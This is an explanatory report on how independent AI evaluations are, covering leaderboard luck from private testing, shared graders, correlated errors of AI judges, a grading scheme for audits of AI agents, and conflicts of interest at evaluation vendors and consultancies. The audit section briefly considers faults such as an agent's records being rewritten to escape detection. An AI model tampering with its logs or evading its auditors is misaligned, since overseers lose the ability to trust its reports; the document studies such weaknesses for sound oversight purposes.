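Every Arena score depends partly on luck, such as who happened to vote, so the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

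LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who chooses the best of several scores exploits this random error. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, as the published margins roughly imply, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

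LMArena's stronger argument was that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky early score shrinks. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers' own estimates are inconsistent. One passage in their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The evidence for a large and lasting boost from luck alone is therefore weak.

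LMArena also said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. It agreed to label some scores "provisional" until they had received 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from LMArena had ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and hide the weaker scores. Several of the researchers had their own interest in the dispute, which they disclosed. They had submitted models from Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard.

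Private testing has another effect, which new votes can't undo. If the 27 versions really differ, the winner will be the one that Arena voters like best, and it will keep winning. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. This is fine for someone choosing a pleasant chatbot, but the ranking could badly mislead a hospital that took it as evidence of accurate medical answers.

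### Training data and tests from the same source

A vendor can sell a developer training data and later test the finished model with entirely different questions. Scale AI, for instance, both sells training data and tests models. Using different questions avoids the reuse that made Osier's score in June unreliable, but the training data and the test still reflect the same people's idea of what matters.

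Suppose Tarnside's pharmacists write 10,000 example conversations for Osier to train on, and then write 1,000 new questions for the audit. If they think of prescription drugs but hardly ever of herbal remedies, the chatbot won't learn about dangerous interactions with those remedies and the audit won't test for them. If the pharmacists also prefer answers that end by recommending a doctor, the chatbot will learn to do this from the training data and score higher on the audit for it.

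Chatbot Arena is a test that also supplies training data, because developers can collect the prompts that its users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. LMArena objected that the true figure for open models was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%.

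The researchers also trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This suggests that the model learned to give answers that score well on this kind of test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

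Developers often train one model on answers written by another, and evaluators often use a model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested what happens when the model that writes the answers is related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

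The researchers measured how far a judge favoured its own student. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges but only 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the preference leakage score for the pair is 20%. For one student model, they varied how closely the writer and the judge were related:

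| Relation between the model that wrote the training data and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for reasons the study doesn't establish. The models are from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

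The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they were probably not favouring them knowingly. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a different style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges apparently favour a familiar style. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. A judge assessing a medical chatbot would probably be more reliable on the size of a dose than on whether a warning was clear enough.

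### The same grader in development and audit

The problem is worse when an auditor uses the same grader that the developer used in training. Suppose Osier's chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers and an AI grader flags 90 of them. Osier trains the chatbot until it stops giving those 90. If Tarnside then audits the chatbot with the same grader, it will miss all ten that remain. A human pharmacist who misses 20% of dangerous answers is a worse grader overall than the AI, but would find about eight of those ten if the pharmacist's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

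Switching to another company's model may not help Tarnside much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

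A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a panel of judges solves the problem. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The panel matched that majority on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

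The shortfall was smaller on two other sets of questions, at 14 and 8 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less than the models' do. Kohli's effective numbers were 4.0 to 5.8 for the annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

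Newer and better models still seem to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found similar overlap in the errors of a panel of 21 judge configurations.

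| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 smaller models, each with 2 kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The studies disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models, with correlations of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because company and family names are weak evidence of independence.

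Studies of forecasting have found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. None of these studies tested safety audits, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

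### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to include shared models in a judgement of independence. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, which may be the subject of an audit or may carry it out. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Axis | What it covers | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
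| Principal | Who controls and pays the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| Substrate | AI components that the auditor shares with the audited system | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence | Who could have altered the records | The agent's own account | Records made in secure hardware, so that even the provider can't fake them unnoticed |

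The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. An auditor that runs the audited company's own model therefore gets 0, even if a regulator appointed it. If a company won't say which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

By one calculation, a fairly ordinary internal audit would detect and report only 5.9% of the faults that a first agent missed. In this audit, a company's own staff use a second agent from the same model family as the first and rely on the provider's logs. The figure is based on three assumptions: each agent misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses come from causes that the two agents share, and the staff report 60% of what the second agent finds. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the staff report 60% of those, which gives 5.9%.

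That result covers two of the four kinds of fault in the model. For the other two, which include someone rewriting the logs, detection is zero because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that such faults leave no usable trace in ordinary logs. They also leave out anything human staff might find through their own testing. When they varied the shared-cause and reporting assumptions, the 5.9% estimate ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result shows how badly a shared model could weaken an audit, but nobody has measured this effect in a real audit.

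In the same calculation, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family detects 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model, an automatic rule checker and better-protected records detects 51.6%, or 30.6% on a less favourable assumption about how different its tools are. This suggests that an outside auditor is not automatically independent. But the size of the gap depends on the assumed numbers, including the 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds. A company under pressure to launch a product might report much less.

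The weakest-link rule can also be misleading. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it answers to the company, while an audit with 2 on every axis gets a 2 but detects 45.8% in the main calculation. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this problem and want auditors to publish all three grades. A hospital would probably learn more from the three grades than from the overall one, if someone explained them.

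### Secret tests and second test suites

Keeping test questions secret is a good defence against training on the answers, but only if there are enough of them. If a model solved 25% of FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The test would probably expose a model whose true score was 5%, but not one whose true score was 20%.

Secret test questions can also become less effective with use. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to read the questions as they arrive. Even without reading them, it can test many versions and learn from the scores which changes raise them. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting how many versions a developer may test at once, perhaps to three, and publishing every score permanently.

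Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Everyone who had relied on the earlier version was exposed to the same errors. An evaluator can reduce this risk by paying outside experts to check the questions in confidence, although each additional reader could leak them.

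In September 2026, Epoch AI tried a different approach with 68 mathematics problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August. A model trained before then can't have memorised the solutions. As people publish solutions, Epoch AI can compare newer models on the problems that remained unsolved when their training data ended. This works well in mathematics, where people can often check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Tarnside can't do the same with drug interactions, because it needs to know the safe answer before it can mark the chatbot's.

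A secret test can still have the same blind spots as the developer's own tests. A second test suite can cover some of them, but if Brilliant and colleagues were right about software teams, asking another group of pharmacists to follow the same instructions won't help much. Tarnside's second suite could use real questions from patients, including badly worded ones, and have doctors mark the answers instead of an AI grader.

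The second suite doesn't have to be as good as the first. Osier's tests and Tarnside's original suite each miss 20% of faults, and with a correlation of 0.5 they jointly miss 12%. A new suite that misses 40% of faults, independently of Osier's tests, would lower the joint figure to 8%. To benefit, Tarnside has to investigate any fault that either check reports, which will mean more false alarms.

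A majority vote would lose some of the benefit of adding judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves.

Tarnside can also measure the overlap. It could ask engineers outside both teams to plant 100 known faults in a copy of the chatbot, then run Osier's tests and its own on that copy. If each set of tests misses 20 faults and about four of those are the same, the two sets are close to independent. If 12 are the same, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real overlap could be greater.

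For AI graders, a set of answers already marked by people can serve the same purpose. Li and colleagues used such a set to adjust an AI grader's scores, which reduced its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Changing the grader's instructions did not reduce the bias.

A developer can keep buying tests from a vendor and still get an independent audit. Osier could keep using Tarnside's suite for practice, including the failed questions and notes that make it useful to engineers, and have another organisation build and mark the audit. That organisation would have to ask which models, data and writing guidelines Tarnside had used, or it might unknowingly use the same ones.

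## Working for AI companies and for regulators at once

Suppose the regulator that demanded Osier's certificate has nobody who can test a chatbot, so it hires Tarnside as an adviser. Tarnside still sells test questions and advice to Osier, so its opinion of medical chatbots now affects one of its best customers. The regulator may ask Tarnside to draft the test that Osier will have to pass, and Tarnside will learn of the regulator's plans before Osier's rivals do.

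US procurement law treats problems like these as organisational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business could bias its government work or give it an unfair advantage.

### The three conflicts in procurement law

The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, first named three types of conflict in a 1995 decision, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. In January 2025 the Defense Department and two other agencies proposed defining them in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The table paraphrases their proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

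| Conflict | Proposed meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | The contractor has interests that give it a reason to be less than impartial | Tarnside advises the regulator on Osier's chatbot while Osier is a client |
| Biased ground rules | Under one government contract, the contractor influences the requirements or selection criteria for another | Tarnside writes the specification for the regulator's next testing contract, then bids for it |
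| Unequal access to information | The government gives the contractor information that other bidders lack and that would help it win a contract | Tarnside sees rival vendors' prices while advising the regulator, then bids against them |

Congress ordered these definitions in December 2022, but a wider rewrite of the FAR has overtaken the proposal. Agencies are applying the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the standing regulation while formal rulemaking continues (George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). The rewrite left the definitions out of the part where they would have gone, and the council in charge promised a policy later (Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*). In June 2026 the White House budget office announced the first of three releases of formal proposals (OMB, 2026). That release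 did not include Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules (Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*).

The rewritten Part 9, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the older principles of preventing "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and preventing unfair competitive advantage. A contractor may not evaluate its own bids or a competitor's without safeguards. A contractor that helps write the work statement for a competitive purchase generally may not supply what the government then buys, though there are exceptions, for instance if several contractors helped write the statement. The rules also cover non-profits, and an agency head or a senior delegate can waive them in writing.

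These rules were designed mainly to protect the government as a buyer. A safety test that Tarnside drafted to favour Osier would not fit the proposed definition of biased ground rules, because Osier isn't bidding for a government contract. If Tarnside used the regulator's plans to win more work from Osier, that would not be unequal access either. A government lawyer would probably have to treat both as impaired objectivity. The three categories are still useful for sorting the ways a vendor can misuse a double role.

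### Impaired objectivity

The management consultancy McKinsey worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for makers of opioid painkillers at the same time. The fullest account is *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. By then, the FDA had paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008. Between 2004 and 2019, McKinsey also carried out at least 75 projects for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, an opioid that helped cause an epidemic of addiction and overdoses.

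At least 22 McKinsey consultants worked for both the FDA and opioid makers. The firm gave the committee staffing information for 37 of its 76 FDA contracts, and each of the 37 involved at least one consultant who also worked for Purdue, though not always at the same time.

In 2011 the FDA paid McKinsey $1.8 million to rethink how one of its offices should work. The office monitors drugs already on sale and was then helping to set up a safety programme for opioids. Four of the nine consultants on the project were also working for Purdue. One of the Purdue projects involved writing scripts for the company to use at an FDA meeting about the safety of OxyContin for children.

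Jeff Smith, a McKinsey partner, worked on 28 of the 37 FDA contracts and at least eight Purdue projects. In 2017 he began helping to modernise the FDA's Office of New Drugs while helping Purdue to reorganise. Purdue's plans included an insomnia drug that it would soon submit to the same office for approval.

McKinsey replied in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), issued the day the committee published its findings. The firm maintained that its FDA work concerned administration and operations, and that it had never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or specific drugs. It called its past work for opioid makers lawful but below its own standards, and said it had stopped advising on opioids in 2019.

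This is a partial defence. Redesigning an office affects drug companies less directly than judging a drug does, and none of the overlaps proves that McKinsey slanted its advice. But McKinsey was helping to define the office's role in monitoring drug safety, which matters a great deal to a company whose drugs the office monitors.

The FDA could not take the conflict into account because it didn't know about it. Ten of the contracts explicitly required McKinsey to disclose conflicts, but the FDA told senators that it was not aware of any disclosure. The agency learned about the opioid clients from press reports in early 2021. McKinsey pointed out that its proposals had often mentioned its experience in the drug industry, but the committee found these references too vague to reveal the conflict.

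McKinsey had also promised the FDA a cooling-off period, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. Consultants who served the agency would not move to a "competitively sensitive project" for a significant period, "typically two years". But between November 2014 and September 2017, McKinsey assigned one or more consultants to Purdue projects and to Sentinel, the FDA's drug-monitoring programme, at around the same time.

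In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, the Justice Department announced. The case was mainly about its advice on selling OxyContin, so the sum is a poor measure of what the double role cost it. McKinsey admitted the facts about the overlapping staff but not legal liability. According to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brian Boynton Delivers Remarks Announcing the Resolution*, it also admitted that it had not told the FDA about the overlap.

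If McKinsey had kept its promise, the FDA's advisers would not have recently worked for Purdue, but their employer would still have had a reason to keep Purdue happy. The 2025 proposal describes firewalls, which restrict the flow of information within a company, mainly as a remedy for unequal access. They do much less about impaired objectivity, because both teams' fees go to the same firm.

The proposal would have listed as an example a case like McKinsey's, in which consultants work for a regulator and a company it regulates at the same time. It would also have let officials accept some risk of impaired objectivity if they judged the risk manageable and outweighed by the benefits of hiring that contractor. This is sensible when the alternative is no expert help, but it works only if the contractor has disclosed the conflict.

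### Ship inspectors paid by shipowners

A similar conflict has existed openly in shipping for much longer. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, set technical standards for ships and inspect ships against them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Many countries also authorise these societies to issue the safety certificates that international treaties require, so a surveyor may be acting for a government while the shipowner pays for the inspection.

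A shipowner who faces expensive repairs could threaten to move to a more lenient classification society. To discourage this, the leading societies have agreed to share a ship's record when it transfers and to require the owner to deal with overdue repairs. Insurers also usually insist that a ship be classed by a society they trust.

To gain recognition under EU law, a classification society must not be controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders, and must not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The European Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition.

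Perhaps the most important restraint on classification societies is that other people can inspect the ships. Port inspectors board foreign vessels, detain dangerous ones and record when a society should have caught the fault. Port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic publish each society's record.

None of this prevents every failure. The tanker *Erika* had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA when it broke up off Brittany in 1999. French courts convicted RINA over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. But American courts rejected Spain's claim for damages against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank in 2002.

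AI evaluation has few of the restraints that apply to ship classification societies. A port inspector can find corrosion that a classification society missed, but a second evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Few insurers yet have enough experience with AI failures to know which evaluators to trust.

### Faculty

Faculty, a London consultancy, has worked for the UK's health service and for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty also resold AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advised organisations on how to use them.

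If the institute asked Faculty to test the safeguards on an OpenAI model, Faculty would be judging a product that it sells. A finding that criminals could easily misuse the model might put off Faculty's customers. It might also bring in work, since worried customers need more advice on using AI safely. As with Apollo's monitoring product, the direction of the bias depends on what the vendor sells and to whom.

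Accenture, a much larger consultancy that partners with OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026. A takeover like this can give an evaluator new conflicts of interest even if its staff keep doing the same work. The government would miss these conflicts if it checked only when signing a contract. The 2025 US proposal would have covered a contractor's affiliates and required the contractor to report new conflicts during the contract.

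### Biased ground rules

McKinsey also advised on government opioid policy. In January 2018, it prepared a memo for Alex Azar, the incoming US health secretary, and consultants who served opioid makers commented on a draft. One was Arnab Ghatak, who had led more than 30 projects for Purdue.

Ghatak told colleagues that he served an opioid manufacturer, then suggested that the health department pay only for opioids with "abuse-deterrent" formulations, which are meant to be harder to misuse. He pointed out that many branded opioids had such formulations and the generics did not. McKinsey had earlier estimated that removing ordinary generics from the market could bring Purdue and a related company about $1.1 billion over three years.

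Some partners objected, including Thomas Latkovic, who worked with government clients. He thought it was a bad idea to ask for Ghatak's views and disputed many of the suggestions, but a later draft still included some of them. Azar could not tell which sentences in the final memo came from someone who worked for Purdue, and the House committee judged that parts of it appeared to suit McKinsey's opioid clients.

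A vendor that helps a government write AI tests has a similar opportunity. Scale AI, which sells training data, also publishes leaderboards based on private questions. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Scale would be the first outside evaluator the institute had approved to test models, and the two would develop the tests together. Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with government institutes.

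Scale could profit from both roles without leaking any test questions. Suppose legal reasoning makes up 30% of the marks on the joint test, and Scale is the leading seller of training data for legal reasoning. Every developer that wants a good score then has a reason to buy from Scale. Scale's staff might have chosen legal reasoning in good faith, because they know models are bad at it, perhaps from making the data.

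That knowledge is also the best argument for involving Scale. A company that supplies many developers sees where their models fail, and a government office without that experience might write a much worse test. A skewed test also does less damage if the scheme is voluntary, though the public then learns less about developers that withhold poor results.

One compromise, based on the US rule on work statements, is for several vendors to write a test together and for officials to make the final choice of subjects. Alternatively, a vendor that writes a government test could agree not to sell training data on the same subjects for a set period. That would be expensive for Scale, whose main business was data, so the institute might have to pay it more or find another vendor.

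### Unequal access to information

In January 2018 Rachel Sherman, a senior FDA official, sent McKinsey partner Navjot Singh what seems to have been a list of opioid-related spending proposals, and asked him to share it only with three named colleagues. About a week later, one of the three, Jeff Smith, forwarded it to a consultant working for Purdue and said he had persuaded Sherman to add the last group of projects. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform could not establish whether anyone shared the document further.

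McKinsey also used its FDA work as a selling point. In 2014 two partners wrote to Purdue's new chief executive that the firm offered an unmatched capability "based on who we know and what we know", and named the FDA as a client. Within a week McKinsey had confirmed several projects for Purdue, including preparation for an FDA advisory committee. In 2016 a partner encouraged colleagues to tell Purdue about their work on Sentinel.

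General experience is hard to separate from inside information. The 2025 proposal would have allowed contractors a "natural advantage" from expertise gained in government work, but not an advantage from non-public information they received from the government. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who has worked for a regulator may know better than most how to test a chatbot, and can properly sell that skill to a developer, but should not sell non-public information such as next year's pass mark.

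Peter Collins was head of international tax at the Australian branch of PwC, one of the big four accounting firms. He signed confidentiality agreements and advised the Australian Treasury on measures to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. He broke those agreements by passing on what he learned to colleagues, who used it to offer multinationals ways around a new law that took effect in January 2016. PwC earned about A$2.5 million from the first stage of this work.

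The Australian Taxation Office noticed in 2016 that companies were quickly restructuring to avoid the new law, and acted against the schemes. But the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers, did not remove Collins's registration until late 2022. The Australian Financial Review brought the case to wide attention in January 2023. In May the Senate published 144 pages of documents, mostly internal PwC emails, that showed the information had spread well beyond Collins.

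PwC Australia's chief executive, Tom Seymour, resigned within days, and the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police. A Senate committee called the affair "a calculated breach of trust". PwC removed several partners. It sold its government consulting business, which had brought in about a fifth of its revenue, to a private equity firm for one Australian dollar, and stopped bidding for federal work until the government allowed it to return in mid-2025.

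PwC lost far more than the A$2.5 million it had gained. By DeAngelo's reasoning, having so much other business to lose should have made the firm careful, but the public did not find out for about seven years, and in the meantime the people who used the information could earn credit for new clients. The confidentiality agreements also depended on the honesty of the people who signed them, much like McKinsey's promise about its staff.

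An AI evaluation vendor may hold secrets that belong to developers as well as to the government. A developer's orders for training data can reveal what its next model will do and where its current one is weak. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to end most of its work with the company. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. In July, it cut about 14% of its staff.

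Customers can therefore punish a vendor for a suspected leak without proof that one has happened. This is an encouraging sign that the market restrains vendors, but Google and OpenAI were protecting their own secrets. They would have had much less reason to leave if they had suspected Scale of treating its customers too favorably in its public rankings.

### Hiring from a small pool of experts

The main argument for letting vendors work for both sides is that governments have few other firms to hire. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that much of the expertise and data needed to build AI evaluations is in the private sector. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen may require biologists, people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and sometimes classified information. A regulator that rejected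 every vendor that also works for developers might be left with testers who had never worked on an advanced model.

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four options for government institutes: building evaluations themselves, building them jointly with contractors, funding outsiders to build them independently, and leaving the work to developers. Joint work combines specialist skills with access to classified information and makes oversight easier, but it costs more and requires coordination. They recommend a larger role for publicly accountable bodies where both developers and outside vendors have other incentives. They also note that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, so institutes can choose from more contractors.

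A shortage of qualified firms is a good reason to hire one with a conflict of interest, but it doesn't justify concealing the conflict. Had it known of McKinsey's conflict, the FDA might well have hired the firm anyway and asked for different consultants. Governments can also limit a vendor's role, for instance by having it run the tests while officials choose the questions and draw the conclusions. They need some experts of their own to do this, because interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

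The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, has also sought contractors. In July 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. With separate lots, the Office can hire a vendor for subjects where the vendor has no conflict of interest and use other vendors for the rest. However, a vendor that tests a developer's model for one risk may still work for that developer on another.

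Under EU spending rules, the Commission can turn down a bidder whose other interests could harm its work on the contract. The AI Act has separate requirements for evaluators. British procurement law requires public bodies to assess conflicts of interest before they seek bids and to confirm in the public notice that they have done so, but they don't have to publish the assessment. These rules also focus mainly on people who influence the choice of contractor, rather than on contractors whose other clients might bias their work.

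In the United States, *FAR Overhaul* requires officials to document their judgement formally only when there is a substantive issue about a conflict. Outsiders who find no record therefore can't tell whether an official checked carefully and found nothing or never checked.

A regulator could learn a lot by comparing a list of the vendor's staff on the government contract with a list of its staff on developers' contracts over the previous two years. The House committee found much of McKinsey's overlap by comparing similar lists, more than a decade after some of the work began.

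## What financial regulators prohibited, and what changed

US procurement officials can accept a contractor's conflict of interest if they think the work is worth the risk. After Enron, financial regulators stopped letting auditors and their clients decide whether to accept some conflicts. They banned certain services, limited the fees auditors could earn from others, and made auditors leave a client after a set time. It is hard to tell whether these rules made audits better.

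### Banned services

Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company while selling it any of eight named kinds of service. A ninth item lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to regulate auditors, add to the list. The PCAOB can also grant exemptions case by case. The firm may sell any other service, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

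The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a longer list of prohibited services. The list applies to auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, and to the other firms in the auditor's network.

| Service to an audited client | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Banned | Banned |
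| Designing financial information systems | Banned | Banned, along with designing financial controls |
| Taking part in management | Banned | Banned |
| Internal audit work | Outsourcing banned | Banned |
| Valuations | Banned | Banned, but a country may allow those with little or no effect on the accounts |
| Tax advice | Allowed with approval, within limits | Banned, with the same exception |
| Payroll services | Not named | Banned |

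Most of these bans address self-review. A few, such as those on representing the client in litigation, address advocacy.

The EU's rules for subsidiaries outside its borders show which services it considers most dangerous. If another firm in the auditor's network sells such a subsidiary a banned service, the auditor can usually continue the audit if it applies safeguards. But no safeguard is enough if the service is bookkeeping, designing financial controls or systems, or taking part in management.

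The American list has barely changed. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* still had the same nine items in April 2026. In 2005 the PCAOB restricted some tax work, including marketing aggressive tax schemes and providing personal tax services to clients' senior finance staff. According to Mintz's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), the SEC relaxed some surrounding rules in amendments that took effect in June 2021. One change shortened the period for which an auditor must have been independent before an American company first lists its shares.

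The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in May 2026 that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own independence rules (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026). A month later he denied that the SEC was trying to weaken the standards (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). The SEC was updating its guidance and considering whether the rules still worked now that private equity firms were buying into accounting firms.

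The EU has also amended its Regulation, and the most recent consolidated version is dated January 2024. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2014/537* (2014) lists a review due by June 2028.

### Limits on fees

The EU also limits how much auditors can earn from the non-audit services it permits. American rating agencies have the same incentive to please paying clients, and they face a stricter limit on their dependence on any one client.

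| Limit | What it measures | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 70% | An auditor's fees for permitted services to a client, against the client's average audit fee over the last three years | The auditor may not charge the excess |
| EU, 15% | All fees from one client, as a share of the auditor's total fees in each of three years | The auditor must discuss the threat with the client's audit committee, which considers a review by a second auditor |
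| SEC, 10% | All revenue from one client, as a share of a rating agency's total in the last financial year | The agency may not issue or maintain a rating that the client asked for |

The 70% cap applies once an auditor has sold a client such services for three consecutive years. If the client paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its last three audits, the limit is 70% of the €1.1 million average, or €770,000. Services that the law requires don't count toward the cap. Under the Regulation's wording, the three-year count seems to restart if the auditor sells none of these services for a year.

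In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's theory, an auditor earned $100,000 in profit from a $1 million audit and another $300,000 from $1 million of consulting. A 70% cap would reduce the consulting profit to $210,000, so the auditor would lose $310,000 a year if the client left, instead of $400,000. The pressure on the auditor would be lower, but still about three times what the audit alone would create.

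The cap also does not account for the size of the client, and Ashbaugh and colleagues objected to fee ratios for the same reason. An auditor of a very large company can stay within the 70% cap and still have millions of euros in non-audit fees to protect.

The 15% rule measures dependence more directly. According to the European Union, both the level and the structure of fees can threaten an auditor's independence. If a client still provides more than 15% of the auditor's total fees after the first discussion, the client's audit committee must decide whether the auditor can stay, for no more than two further years. The committee is part of the client, so the rule depends on directors being willing to replace an auditor that may have been lenient with their company.

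Neither stage is likely to affect the biggest accounting firms. In Reynolds and Francis's figures, even a client that matters a lot to a local office is a tiny part of such a firm's business. The EU measures dependence across the whole firm, so it would miss an office that depended heavily on one client.

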